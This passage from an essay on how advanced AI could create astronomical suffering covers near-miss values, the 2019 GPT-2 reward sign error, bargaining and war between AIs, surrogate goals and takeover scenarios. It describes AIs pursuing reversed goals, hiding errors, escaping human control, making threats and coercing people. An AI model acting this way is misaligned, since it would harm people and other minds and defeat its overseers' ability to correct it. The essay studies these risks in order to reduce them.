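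A small concern for suffering might not be enough if avoiding suffering interfered more with the AI's other goals. Sotala and Gloor give the example of a superintelligence that follows classical utilitarianism, which wants to avoid suffering but also to fill the universe with happy lives as soon as possible. Bostrom once estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses the equivalent of 10^14 potential lives. An AI that took this literally would calculate that spending one day redesigning its robots to be painless would lose more than 8 × 10^18 potential lives. It might therefore send out robots that suffered, even though it cared about them.

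## How nearly correct or flawed values could create suffering

An AI that cared about minds might create them for their own sake on every planet it reached, while an indifferent AI would create them only where they were useful to it. A mistake in the caring AI's idea of a good life could therefore hurt far more minds. The mistake could be a near miss, in which the AI's goal differs slightly from what its makers meant, or it could be in the makers' own values, which the AI could carry out perfectly.

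### Tomasik's near-miss argument

Tomasik argues in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, that an AI with nearly correct values could create suffering. Human values are a tiny fraction of the values an AI could have. A paperclip maximiser's values are far from ours, and it has little reason to fill the universe with creatures like us. Bringing an AI closer to human values makes it more likely to create such creatures, and also more likely to get those values slightly wrong.

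In an example called SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect description, V, of everything humanity values, and its makers tell it to maximise V. A cosmic ray then changes one bit in its memory, and the AI starts to maximise −V. It spreads through every galaxy it can reach and fills them with torment, because V also identifies exactly what people most want to avoid.

Tomasik hopes the cosmic ray example is unrealistic, since error-correcting memory would guard against it. He worries slightly more about human mistakes. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff whether an alarming email, apparently from Google, was real. Charles Delavan replied that it was legitimate and that Podesta should change his password. Delavan later said he had meant to write "illegitimate". His reply led the aide to give hackers access to the account,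 whereas a correct reply or gibberish would have done no harm.

In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy brain is slightly wrong. It fills the universe with minds that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Each region of space would contain far less suffering than in SignFlip, because the AI is not trying to cause suffering.

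Sotala and Gloor describe a more realistic error, in which an AI that learned its values from human history might give too much weight to some that people have since abandoned. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper sexual dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI with similar priorities might refuse to relieve pain for reasons that hardly anyone today would accept.

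People's good intentions already cause harm in this way. Tomasik describes a Buddhist tradition of releasing captive animals, which has become a business. Hunters trap birds to sell to believers, who free them, and the hunters sometimes wait nearby to catch them again. If nobody cared about animals, nobody would trap these birds for release. Tomasik still presumes that human concern for animals today prevents more suffering than it causes.

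### How concern for suffering could backfire

If an error reversed a paperclip maximiser's goal, the universe would lose very few paperclips, because it would have contained hardly any without the AI. Reversing the goal of an AI that wanted to prevent suffering could be much worse. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that opposed suffering could remove at most that amount, but if its goal were reversed, it would create a million times as much.

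Let p be the chance of a reversal, which would produce the maximum possible suffering. If the AI has the goal, expected suffering is at least p times that maximum. If it doesn't, expected suffering is one millionth of the maximum. The goal therefore increases expected suffering whenever p is above one in a million. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic, and the one-millionth figure is invented. If the future without the goal contained a thousandth of the maximum instead, the threshold would be one in a thousand.

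He still thinks concern about suffering is probably very valuable among those who can study these problems, but he is less sure that developers should write it explicitly into an AI's goals. In SignFlip, persuading people to care about insects would only add insects to the victims.

Which goal is safest depends on the error:

| Goal | If the sign is reversed | If the AI is slightly wrong about what makes a mind happy |
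|---|---|---|
| Most happiness minus suffering | As much suffering as possible | Vast numbers of minds that may be miserable |
| Least suffering | As much suffering as possible | Few minds, or none |
| Most happiness, ignoring suffering | As little happiness as possible | Vast numbers of minds that may be miserable |

An AI that ignored suffering would be the safest of these if someone reversed its goal, but that goal would give it no reason to limit suffering if everything worked as planned. An AI that only minimised suffering would not fill galaxies with badly made minds, but it might kill everyone.

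### Whether more alignment work could make things worse

Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of 0% and 100% and highest somewhere in between. With no alignment work, nobody tries to give the AI human values, so it can't narrowly miss them, and with perfect alignment work, it gets them right. The risk peaks between these extremes, so more alignment work raises it before the peak and lowers it afterwards.

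A simple model produces this shape. Suppose an AI has to get ten details of human values right and has the same independent probability of getting each one right. A near miss means getting exactly nine right. Alignment work raises the probability for every detail. As in the takeoff speed example, success results in 1 unit of suffering, a near miss in 20 and a complete failure in 3.

| Chance of getting each detail right | Success | Near miss | Complete failure | Expected suffering |
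|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% | 3.2 units |
| 70% | 2.8% | 12.1% | 85.1% | 5.0 units |
| 90% | 34.9% | 38.7% | 26.4% | 8.9 units |
| 99% | 90.4% | 9.1% | 0.4% | 2.7 units |

In this model, expected suffering rises only because near misses are much worse than complete failures. If both contained 20 units of suffering, every improvement in alignment would reduce expected suffering. The model also assumes that any single mistake is disastrous, but an AI that misjudged only people's taste in music would probably not cause much suffering.

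Nobody has measured how the amount of suffering changes as an AI's values get closer to correct. Tomasik himself doubts that near misses cause more suffering overall than complete failures. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might at least not allow anyone to be eaten alive or tortured, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate both if the simulations produced useful information. An AI that misunderstood sentience might also create far fewer minds that can feel than a well-aligned one would.

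His examples also fit the curve poorly. A reversed sign is a programming mistake, not the result of doing most but not all of the necessary alignment work. More work would usually include more tests, which would make such a mistake less likely to remain.

Current AI may also already be too close to human values to be safely indifferent to people. Language models learn what people love and fear from human writing before any alignment training starts. After being trained on insecure code, GPT-4o sometimes talked about enslaving humans rather than about a goal unrelated to people, such as making paperclips. This is only one kind of experiment, but it gives reason to doubt that abandoning alignment work now would produce an AI with no interest in people. If AI is already fairly close to human values, careful alignment work seems more likely to prevent near misses than to cause them.

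### The sign error of 2019

OpenAI has already reversed a model's goal by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes how the company trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue a piece of text in a positive tone. People chose the best of four samples, and a second program learned from their choices to predict how highly they would rate any text.

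The model learned to maximise a score of roughly this form:

score = r − βK

Here r is the predicted rating, K measures how far the model's writing has moved from the original GPT-2's, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away. Without the penalty, a model can drift into strange text that happens to get a high predicted rating.

A change to the code reversed the sign of the whole score, r − βK, and also the sign of the penalty, βK, for moving away from normal language. The two reversals cancelled out for the penalty but not for the reward, r, so the model in effect maximised −r − βK and learned to write the lowest-rated text it could in fluent English. Reversing only the whole score would have given −r + βK, which rewards a model for moving away from normal language and usually produces gibberish.

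OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a coding error that reversed the reward a model was trained on. The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. They were asleep and noticed only once training had finished. The paper recommends letting any rater halt training that is going wrong, much as a cord lets workers on a Toyota assembly line stop production.

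### Why a superintelligence might be different

The accident shows that skilled programmers can reverse a model's goal without noticing, and that the model may then pursue the reversed goal competently instead of being useless. It also shows that the ratings used to teach a model what people like can teach it what they dislike.

However, the model found only the text that was worst according to fairly narrow ratings, and explicit writing is far from the worst thing that could happen to anyone. SignFlip would require an AI to have a nearly perfect description of human values and make a single fatal mistake in using it. Reversing a crude description might produce a universe full of something that raters had marked down but that could not suffer.

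In an online discussion of the bug, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one participant argued that people would switch off such a system long before it could resist. This participant gave a less than one-in-a-million chance that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before anyone noticed. Another participant's estimate was around 1 in 30,000, down from about 1 in 3,000 before the discussion. Neither had data for calculating such a small probability.

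The sceptical participant thought the bug would be more plausible in an AI that was already very capable when its makers inserted a goal, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way. Modern training partly resembles that method, because companies first teach a model a lot about the world and then shape its behaviour, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. But they shape it over many steps and can test it along the way, instead of inserting one formula that the model follows literally.

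Other participants worried that a capable AI might learn too fast, that its makers might be negligent, or that it might hide the error. Leaving GPT-2 unsupervised for a night was harmless because it could only write, but an AI agent that can use computers might do serious damage in that time, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The sign error is therefore good evidence that such bugs happen, but very weak evidence that one would get past every test of a superintelligence.

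### Goals designed so that their opposites are less terrible

Besides catching errors, developers could choose goals for which a reversal would do less harm. In *Hyperexistential separation*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that an AI's design should be far from any design that would produce a fate worse than death. An AI that maximises a full description of human values, V, fails this test because it is only a minus sign away from one that maximises −V.

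An obvious solution to the risk of a sign flip would be to add a decoy to the AI's goal. The original goal V would become V + W, where W assigns by far the lowest value to some harmless event, such as someone writing a particular string on paper. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with pieces of paper bearing that string instead of tormented people.

Yudkowsky argues that this probably wouldn't work, because a clever AI would realise that nobody would mass-produce these pieces of paper unless W had singled them out. The AI's surest way to prevent their production would be to remove W from its successors' goals, which would leave V unprotected. He suggests instead choosing an event that would happen at least once anyway, and giving it just enough weight for the AI to make a small effort to prevent it.

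His preferred solution for early systems is never to give an AI a full description of human values. The AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any large effect on the world that its operators had not approved. It would not need a description of which effects were worst, so reversing its goal would not make it pursue them.

People who train an AI with examples could also use the same label for death and for fates worse than death. Suppose an AI rates an ordinary day at 0, death at −100 and endless torture at −1,000,000. If the signs flip, it will prefer torture to everything else. If it instead rates both death and torture at −100, the reversed AI will have no preference between them, and killing people will usually be easier than keeping them alive to torture. But an AI working properly would also have no preference, so in an emergency it might leave people who can't be saved in agony.

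Such designs could not prevent every disaster. Yudkowsky thinks any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that would destroy it. But he thinks it is realistic to stay far away from lasting torment, because an AI would have to aim at a very specific kind of outcome to cause it, while an AI with most simple goals would merely kill us.

The proposal is harder to apply to language models. They are trained on many descriptions of torture, so developers can't easily keep torture out of a model's knowledge, even if they leave it out of the model's goal. A limited AI would also be unable to do much of what a benevolent superintelligence might do about suffering, because relieving suffering in unfamiliar kinds of minds would require a good understanding of it.

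Sotala and Gloor suggest adding a fallback goal, a simpler and less ambitious aim that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. For example, the AI might only try to buy time while people worked on alignment. The approach seems promising because avoiding a terrible future should require getting fewer details right than creating an ideal one. But people with different values would have to agree on the checks, and the fallback would have to start at the right moment.

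### When alignment succeeds with flawed values

None of these precautions helps if an AI's makers have bad values and the AI does exactly what they want. Dale and Saad write in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that aligning AI with human preferences could cause catastrophe as easily as prevent it, given humanity's moral record.

Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, think discussions of AI safety have neglected this possibility. They divide the risks of suffering into three categories:

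- **Human misuse of AI:** for example, governments using it for repression or companies using it to run factory farms more efficiently.
- **Uncontrolled, misaligned AI:** for example, an AI that exploits people as resources or causes suffering as a side effect.
- **Uncontrolled AI with flawed human values:** for example, an AI that spreads factory farming, or copies lives that contain severe and chronic suffering.

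The last category is their main concern. They want governments and developers to assess how AI systems affect suffering, make preventing it a priority, keep AI under responsible human control and cooperate internationally. Their categories describe who or what might cause the harm but not how likely it is. The categories also overlap, since people using a controlled AI could expand factory farming, and so could an uncontrolled AI.

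An AI that cared only about humans could give people wonderful lives while ignoring other sentient beings. Sotala and Gloor point out that it might be indifferent to suffering among its own digital workers, or among animals in its simulations. It might also spread wildlife to other planets because people find forests beautiful, without considering what life there would be like for the animals.

Giving people too much freedom could also be dangerous. Sotala and Gloor imagine developers who instruct an AI to give everyone a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If one in a million of today's eight billion people used a planet for cruelty, there would be 8,000 such planets. If each had ten billion victims, the total would be 10,000 times the number of people alive now. A ban on torture would prevent this if the AI could enforce it.

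### A utilitarian AI in a hurry

Bostrom estimates that 10^14 potential lives are lost for every second of delay. One can use this estimate to calculate how long a classical utilitarian AI would wait in order to make its robots painless.

The earlier example had 10^19 miserable supervisors spread across ten million galaxies. If each of their lives is as bad as a happy life is good, preventing their suffering is worth a delay of 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours. If the redesign takes longer, the AI sends the robots that suffer. An AI that gave suffering a thousand times as much weight would wait just over three years.

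Both figures would be larger if new supervisors kept replacing the old ones, because there would be more miserable lives to prevent. The AI might also send the first robots immediately and transmit a painless design later. Sotala and Gloor call this kind of AI uncooperative because it makes no concessions to people with other moral views. An AI that did make concessions could accept a short delay, since many people would think the wait worthwhile if it prevented so much suffering.

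### Cruel and retributive rulers

Some people want others to suffer. The Romans watched gladiators, some of them convicted criminals, fight to the death for entertainment. Sotala and Gloor also discuss Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that punished even "impure thoughts" with rituals amounting to torture and gave members electric shocks. Its leaders had limited resources and had to hide from the police, but a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would not face either constraint.

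Unlike sadism, the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer is common. Tomasik notes that for thousands of years, many Christians and Muslims have considered eternal torment a just punishment for unbelievers. He also saw many progressives express pleasure at the personal misfortunes of members of the first Trump administration. Such pleasure usually does little harm, but it shows that people with very different beliefs can wish to see others punished.

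Death now limits how long anyone can punish a prisoner. If advanced medicine or computer copies of brains removed that limit, a regime could torture 100,000 prisoners for a million years each. That would total 10^11 years of torture, or more than 12 years for every person alive today. A regime that was not especially cruel by historical standards could do this if most of its citizens thought the sentences were fair.

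Tomasik thinks human nature offers some protection, because few people would want to create as much suffering as possible. An AI with a reversed goal would have no such reluctance. A human ruler is therefore less likely to produce the worst outcome, but may be more likely to produce a lesser but still terrible one. AI could also create and mistreat minds to threaten its rivals, which is a problem of conflict more than of flawed values.

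### Making the neglect of animals permanent

Animals can suffer even when no one in charge wants to hurt them. The Center for Reducing Suffering examined rules for AI and found that they systematically leave out animals' interests. The few that mention animals usually treat them as resources for people or as parts of an ecosystem.

This would matter less if future generations could change the rules. But DiGiovanni warns that the first AI able to defeat its competitors and protect its goals from human interference could begin a "persistent state", a condition of the world that lasts for a very long time. If that AI's goals gave no weight to animals, it might disregard them permanently.

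If an AI preserved today's rate of slaughter for a million years, farmers would kill about 8.8 × 10^16 land animals on Earth alone. Settling other planets could raise the number much further. DiGiovanni adds that the distances between settlements could make it very hard for people to agree on reforms later.

An AI that faithfully served human wishes might still replace livestock farms with cultivated meat if it learned people's values from what they would choose given a good alternative, rather than from what they buy.

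### The fear of too much compassion for AI

Some people worry that AI developers care too much about non-human minds. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create vast numbers of happy AIs.

Utilitarians give equal weight to equal happiness, whoever feels it, so if AIs could get more happiness than humans from the same electricity, giving AIs nearly all the resources would maximize total happiness. The commentary discusses a compromise by Shulman and Bostrom in which AIs that benefit more from resources than humans do receive 99.99% of them and humans keep 0.01%. It compares the human share to a terrarium, although 0.01% of ten million galaxies would be a thousand galaxies.

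Its greater concern is that nobody could guarantee this share. If voters decided to keep humans in control of AI, for example, a few utilitarian employees might release a powerful AI because they trusted its values more than the voters'. Even employees who did not want humanity to die out might do this if they considered a risk of extinction acceptable.

The evidence that developers think this way is thin. Part of it is a personal estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and that another 5% or so accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. AI Frontiers also lists personal and professional ties between company leaders and effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible, but knowing utilitarians does not make someone willing to sacrifice humanity.

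The commentary is mainly about human survival, but the plan it warns about could also increase suffering. Developers might hand the universe to AIs they believed were blissful and be wrong about how those AIs felt. That would be MisconfiguredMinds on a cosmic scale, and there might be no humans left to correct the mistake.

AI Frontiers recommends that AIs instead follow Eigenism, a theory in which people give more weight to the wellbeing of those more closely connected to them. This would protect humans but could give very little weight to farm animals and unfamiliar digital minds, as Leighton and Veldran fear. Although the two sides disagree about how much non-human minds should count, they agree that no AI should escape human control to impose an answer.

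### Whether people would correct the errors

The most natural reply to these fears is that people who control AI want good outcomes and will fix whatever goes wrong. OpenAI's researchers did not want their model to write obscenities, and they could correct the problem once they woke up and saw it. Most people would also want to correct an AI that created miserable minds by mistake, so Sotala and Gloor expect general alignment research to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering too.

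Sotala and Gloor also discuss an argument by Carl Shulman that even weak benevolence could make the future good overall. Suppose people devote 1% of their resources to minds designed for the greatest possible happiness and 0.01% to minds designed for the greatest possible suffering. If happiness and suffering take the same resources to produce, there will be a hundred times as much happiness as suffering. A classical utilitarian would consider this outcome very good, but the amount of suffering could still be astronomical.

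The reply is strongest when an error is easy to see, the people in charge dislike it and they still have the power to change the AI. A near miss that appears during testing meets all three conditions, but one that appears after the AI has taken control does not meet the third. Flawed values, such as those behind factory farming, are a harder case because the people in charge may not see them as errors.

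People have corrected such failings before, often after long campaigns by those who noticed them first. Future campaigners would need an AI that allowed its values to change, and enough time before settlers carried the old values to other stars. By Bostrom's estimate, waiting a century would mean losing about 3 × 10^23 potential lives, or about three billionths of the 10^32 century-long biological lives he thinks the accessible universe could support. Even a classical utilitarian should therefore be willing to wait a century if the delay would improve the rest of the future by more than a few parts in a billion.

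## How competition and conflict could create suffering

An agent with dangerous rivals may not have time to correct flawed values. Rivals are more likely after a slow takeoff, which lets other projects catch up with the leader. Bostrom uses the term "multipolar scenario" for a future in which no single agent takes over the world. Suffering could grow in such a future even if every agent in it would prefer less suffering.

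### Wages when workers can be copied

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an economy where cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, regulation is light and property rights are secure. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the book, he expects human wages to fall to roughly the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a person needs to live on.

The substitutes might be emulations, which are computer copies of human brains. Suppose an emulation costs $1 an hour to run and the going wage is $10. Each new copy earns its owner $9 an hour in profit, so people keep making copies until the wage falls to about $1. A human who needs $5 an hour for food and rent can't live on that. The wage just covers the emulation's running cost, and its owner will want to switch it off once it earns less than it costs. The next part of the guide, *Superintelligence 18*,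 adds that owners may often find it convenient to copy a worker for one task and then shut the copy down, which in a sense kills a person.

Emulations don't get hungry, so low wages need not make them miserable, but competition could if the most productive state of mind is an unpleasant one. If anxious copies did 5% more work than calm ones for the same running cost, competition would push the price of work down to the cost of using anxious copies. A firm that used calm copies would then lose about five cents on every dollar it spent. Even owners who hated making anyone anxious would have to switch or close. Natural selection takes many generations to spread a useful trait, but a firm could replace its entire workforce in an afternoon by copying its best worker.

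Robin Hanson describes a similar economy in *The Age of Em* (2016). He too expects wages close to subsistence, but he thinks most emulated workers would be content. Employers would mainly copy a few hundred highly productive people, many of whom would enjoy working hard. The copies would never be cold or ill and could spend their free time in luxurious virtual surroundings. Bostrom considers some of these reasons for optimism, including selection for people who like to work, but does not find them conclusive.

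Hanson's optimism and Bostrom's pessimistic scenario assume different things about whether the mood that gets the most work out of a mind per dollar is pleasant. Ordinary experience gives Hanson some support, since people who enjoy a job tend to keep at it. But mild worry makes people check their work, and the most productive mood may vary with the job. Nobody has data on workers whose employers can edit their emotions directly.

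One person willing to be copied could supply billions of workers, but that willingness wouldn't show that the copies were content. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, one participant argues that some people would agree to be copied with almost no assurances about what happened to the copy, because they wouldn't regard it as themselves. Some would even agree to extensive experiments on the copy's mind.

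Competition could also end suffering by eliminating conscious experience. Bostrom thinks artificial minds might eventually not be conscious if consciousness didn't help them earn wages. Until then, a rule that bound every employer could keep anxious workers from outcompeting calm ones. A rule in only one country might just move the anxious workers abroad, but a singleton, a single authority governing the whole world, would not have this problem. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom recommend planning in advance which kinds of digital minds to create.

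### Why rational agents might fight

War destroys things that both sides value, so agents that can foresee this have a reason to settle. Political scientists have long tried to explain why states fight anyway. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argued that most explanations fail because they don't show what stops the two sides from finding a deal that both would prefer to fighting.

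Suppose two AIs, Red and Blue, dispute a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by going to war, even if it won. If each has a 0.5 chance of winning, each expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war. Any split that gives Red between 0.4 and 0.6 is then at least as good as war for both. But if each believes its own chance is 0.7, each expects 0.6 from war and demands at least that much. Their demands add up to at least 1.2, so no split of the prize can satisfy both.

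A little overconfidence need not cause a war. If two AIs each put their chance of winning at 0.6 and war would cost each of them 0.1, each would expect 0.5 from fighting, so an equal split would just satisfy them. A peaceful split exists whenever the two believed chances add up to no more than 1 plus the combined costs of war. More destructive weapons therefore leave more room for agreement, though they would also make any war that did break out worse. With costs of 0.2 each, the AIs could split the prize equally even if both believed their chance was 0.7.

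Only losses that the agents care about give them a reason to avoid war. Fearon mentions that leaders may choose war because soldiers and citizens suffer the harm instead of them, although he sets this explanation aside. An AI indifferent to suffering would always be in the position of such a leader. If its robots and simulated strategists suffered in the war, their suffering would give it no extra reason to make peace.

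Fearon argues that when rational agents misjudge each other's strength, the cause must be private information. They could try to clear up the disagreement by talking, but each side has a reason to lie. Say Blue doesn't know whether Red is strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.3 chance, and considers the two equally likely. A strong Red would accept 0.6 and a weak Red would accept 0.2:

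| Blue's offer to Red | If Red is weak | If Red is strong | Blue's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Peace, Blue keeps 0.4 | Peace, Blue keeps 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | Peace, Blue keeps 0.8 | War, Blue expects 0.2 | 0.5 |

Blue does better on average with the low offer, even though it brings a 50% chance of war. Red can't prevent war by announcing that it is strong, because a weak Red would say the same. If Blue could reliably inspect Red, it would make the right offer each time, get 0.6 on average and never fight.

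Agents can also fight because they can't trust each other to keep a deal. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down. For example, suppose Red and Blue dispute a prize that yields 1 this year and 1 next year. Red has a 0.7 chance of winning a war now but only a 0.1 chance next year, because Blue is quickly getting stronger. Red would lose 0.1 from fighting in either year, even if it won. A war now would settle who gets both years' yield, so Red expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 from attacking. Next year, Red would expect 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from fighting, so Blue could keep that year's entire yield, and Red can't trust a promise to share it. Even if Blue hands over all of this year's yield, Red gets only 1, so it attacks now.

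Both would be better off if Blue gave Red all of this year's yield and 0.4 of next year's. Red would get 1.4 instead of the 1.3 it expects from war, and Blue would get 0.6 instead of 0.5. But once Blue was stronger, it would have no reason to hand over the 0.4. Recursive self-improvement could shift power this much within months, so an AI that had fallen slightly behind might think this was its last chance to attack.

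### Whether greater intelligence would prevent war

AIs might be much better than governments at revealing information and keeping promises. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that AIs with general abilities at or above human level could let rivals inspect copies of themselves. They could also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty.

Inspection is risky because a rival might find and exploit a weakness. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) studied agents that reveal secrets only under agreed conditions. For instance, Red might disclose its military strength only after Blue had committed not to use the information to attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that under certain conditions such agents can avoid wasteful outcomes without a mediator.

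Clifton gives several reasons why these solutions might not work in practice. Early AIs might learn to start destructive wars before they learned to make themselves transparent. An AI might also take so long to redesign itself that its rivals pulled ahead. Far more advanced AIs might be too complicated to inspect, so others could find out how willing one was to fight only by running expensive simulations of it. If those simulations contained minds that could suffer, running them to keep the peace could itself cause suffering.

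Being able to make unbreakable promises can cause war. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If neither can immediately check what the other has done, both may commit before discovering that their demands are incompatible. Each could add a clause that cancels its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But a rival that knew about the clause could exploit it by demanding more, so each AI might prefer to leave it out.

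Clifton thinks honesty and credibility cannot fully remove this danger, because agents must sometimes commit before they know what others will do. AIs might also make more threats if their threats were more believable.

Some AIs might value harming their rivals. Clifton suggests that training could produce spite if it rewarded agents for beating their opponents rather than for doing well in absolute terms. In the model with equal chances and costs of 0.1, if each AI values a loss to its rival half as much as an equal gain to itself, the range of acceptable splits shrinks from 0.4–0.6 to about 0.47–0.53. A much smaller misjudgement can then start a war.

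Greater intelligence would therefore probably prevent many wars caused by bad forecasts or unreliable promises, especially between mature AIs with time to inspect each other. It would help less during a transition in which power shifts quickly and an AI may be able to attack before it can prove its intentions.

### Threats against an agent that cares

A benevolent superintelligence might give up a galaxy to save a trillion minds from torture. A rival could take advantage of that by building computers full of minds and threatening to make them suffer. The same threat would fail against a paperclip maximiser, which would not give up even one paperclip to save them. If the benevolent AI gave in, nobody would have to suffer, but if it refused, the rival might carry out the threat so that others would believe its next one.

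Suppose the rival demands 10 units of resources, carrying out the threat would use up 1 unit of its own, and the benevolent AI considers the suffering as bad as losing 50. Giving in would avoid the greater loss, but it would encourage more threats. The benevolent AI could instead bind itself never to give in. A rival that knew this in advance would have nothing to gain by making the threat. But if the rival didn't believe the promise, or had already bound itself to punish refusal, the minds would suffer.

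A surrogate goal is an extra goal that makes an agent care about something harmless, so that others can threaten that instead. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with Bob, whose AI makes business decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market.

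Bob can make his AI care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money, and Bob's AI will be just as likely to give in. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100, but Bob's business is unharmed. In Clifton's example, the harmless substitute for an AI that cared about suffering might be a simulation of clouds.

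If Bob's AI cares equally about both threats, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could give her a reason by making his AI slightly less likely to give in to the original threat. Alice also has to believe that the AI really cares about burned money, because otherwise she would expect it to ignore a threat to burn it.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to both threats in the same way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. Simply instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Two methods did much better:

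- **Fine-tuning:** they trained a model to give the same responses to money-burning threats as to ordinary ones.
- **Three separate prompts:** the model detected a money-burning threat, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original.

The separate prompts had fewer side effects than fine-tuning. When money was at risk of being burned but nobody was making a threat, the prompts changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. But the experiments used old models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and only let them give in or refuse. The results show that a model can imitate the required behaviour in simple cases, but not that a suspicious rival would trust it.

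### Making conflict less harmful

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example in which two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative who can demand the desert or hold back. By default, the representatives back their demands with armies, so if both demand the desert, the countries go to war.

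The countries don't know how their representatives will play. They agree to send them without armies and to reward them as if two conflicting demands still led to war:

| Representatives' choices | Default result for the two countries | Results the representatives act on | Real result under the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| One demands, the other holds back | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
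| Both hold back | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same choices. Conflicting demands no longer cause a war, and neither country does worse in any row. If each representative independently demanded the desert a quarter of the time, war would break out one time in 16. Replacing war with the peaceful result would raise each country's average from 0.75 to 1. The agreement helps even if nobody can estimate these probabilities.

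Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other's, because otherwise one country could secretly send an army and take the desert.

The main weakness is that making conflict less harmful can encourage agents to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an agent that demands 60% of a resource because it expects its rival to accept an agreement to limit the harm from conflict. It would have demanded 50% if it had known that the rival would reject any such agreement. A rival that foresaw this might refuse to agree. To reassure it, the agent would have to prove that its demands were no higher than they would have been without the agreement, which is difficult.

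Timing matters for the same reason. An AI that sets its demands while it could still suffer real losses has a reason to keep them moderate, so it may need to adopt its surrogate goal before making other commitments. A well-meant safety rule could prevent it from ever adopting one. If developers forbade the AI to change its values without human approval and a war then killed all the humans, no one could approve the change. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers could rule these improvements out by mistake.

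Agents can also keep their original demands and renegotiate only when these clash, an approach set out in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). For example, one AI might demand half the influence over a successor's values while another demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, they could agree to struggle for control without the device, so that losing would no longer mean everything was destroyed.

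A safe Pareto improvement may still leave a lot of conflict. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies the idea to Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve and both do badly if both dare. When both dare, the agreement chooses at random between the original disaster and a good outcome. This reduces each player's loss from 9 to an average of 2, but the disaster still happens 5 times out of 12.

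These agreements are also safe only for the parties that make them. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AIs could settle disputes by simulating a war and accepting its result. This would spare people and cities, but if the simulated soldiers could feel, they would suffer instead. Two AIs indifferent to that suffering would consider the simulation better than a real war, however many simulated soldiers suffered.

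### Whether a weaker AI would cause more suffering

*Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, posted on LessWrong in March 2026, argues that if a misaligned superintelligence is going to defeat humanity, people should hope it is very powerful. A far superior AI might kill everyone within hours or days. One that was barely superhuman would have to fight a long war with cruder weapons, and might force people to work for it because it couldn't yet build good enough robots.

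The post compares this to factory farming, which exists partly because people can't yet make animal products as cheaply without animals. Likewise, an AI that wanted something like human company might keep real people and alter them to suit it if it weren't capable enough to build a substitute from scratch. Breeders have done something similar to dogs, giving some of them bodies that cause chronic pain.

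The argument is plausible for people alive during the takeover, but *P(s-risks to contemporary humans)*, another LessWrong post, gives reasons to think misalignment is much more likely to kill them than to keep them alive and suffering. The post treats the probabilities as very uncertain. An AI that needed workers might also get more work from healthy, willing people than from terrified prisoners.

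A weak AI has more reason to bargain than a strong one, because a long war would harm it more. Suppose it had a 60% chance of winning, and war would harm each side as much as losing 30% of the disputed resources. Any split that gave the AI between 30% and 90% of those resources would then be at least as good as war for both sides. But if the AI expected to become much stronger within a year, people might not trust it to keep the agreement and might attack first.

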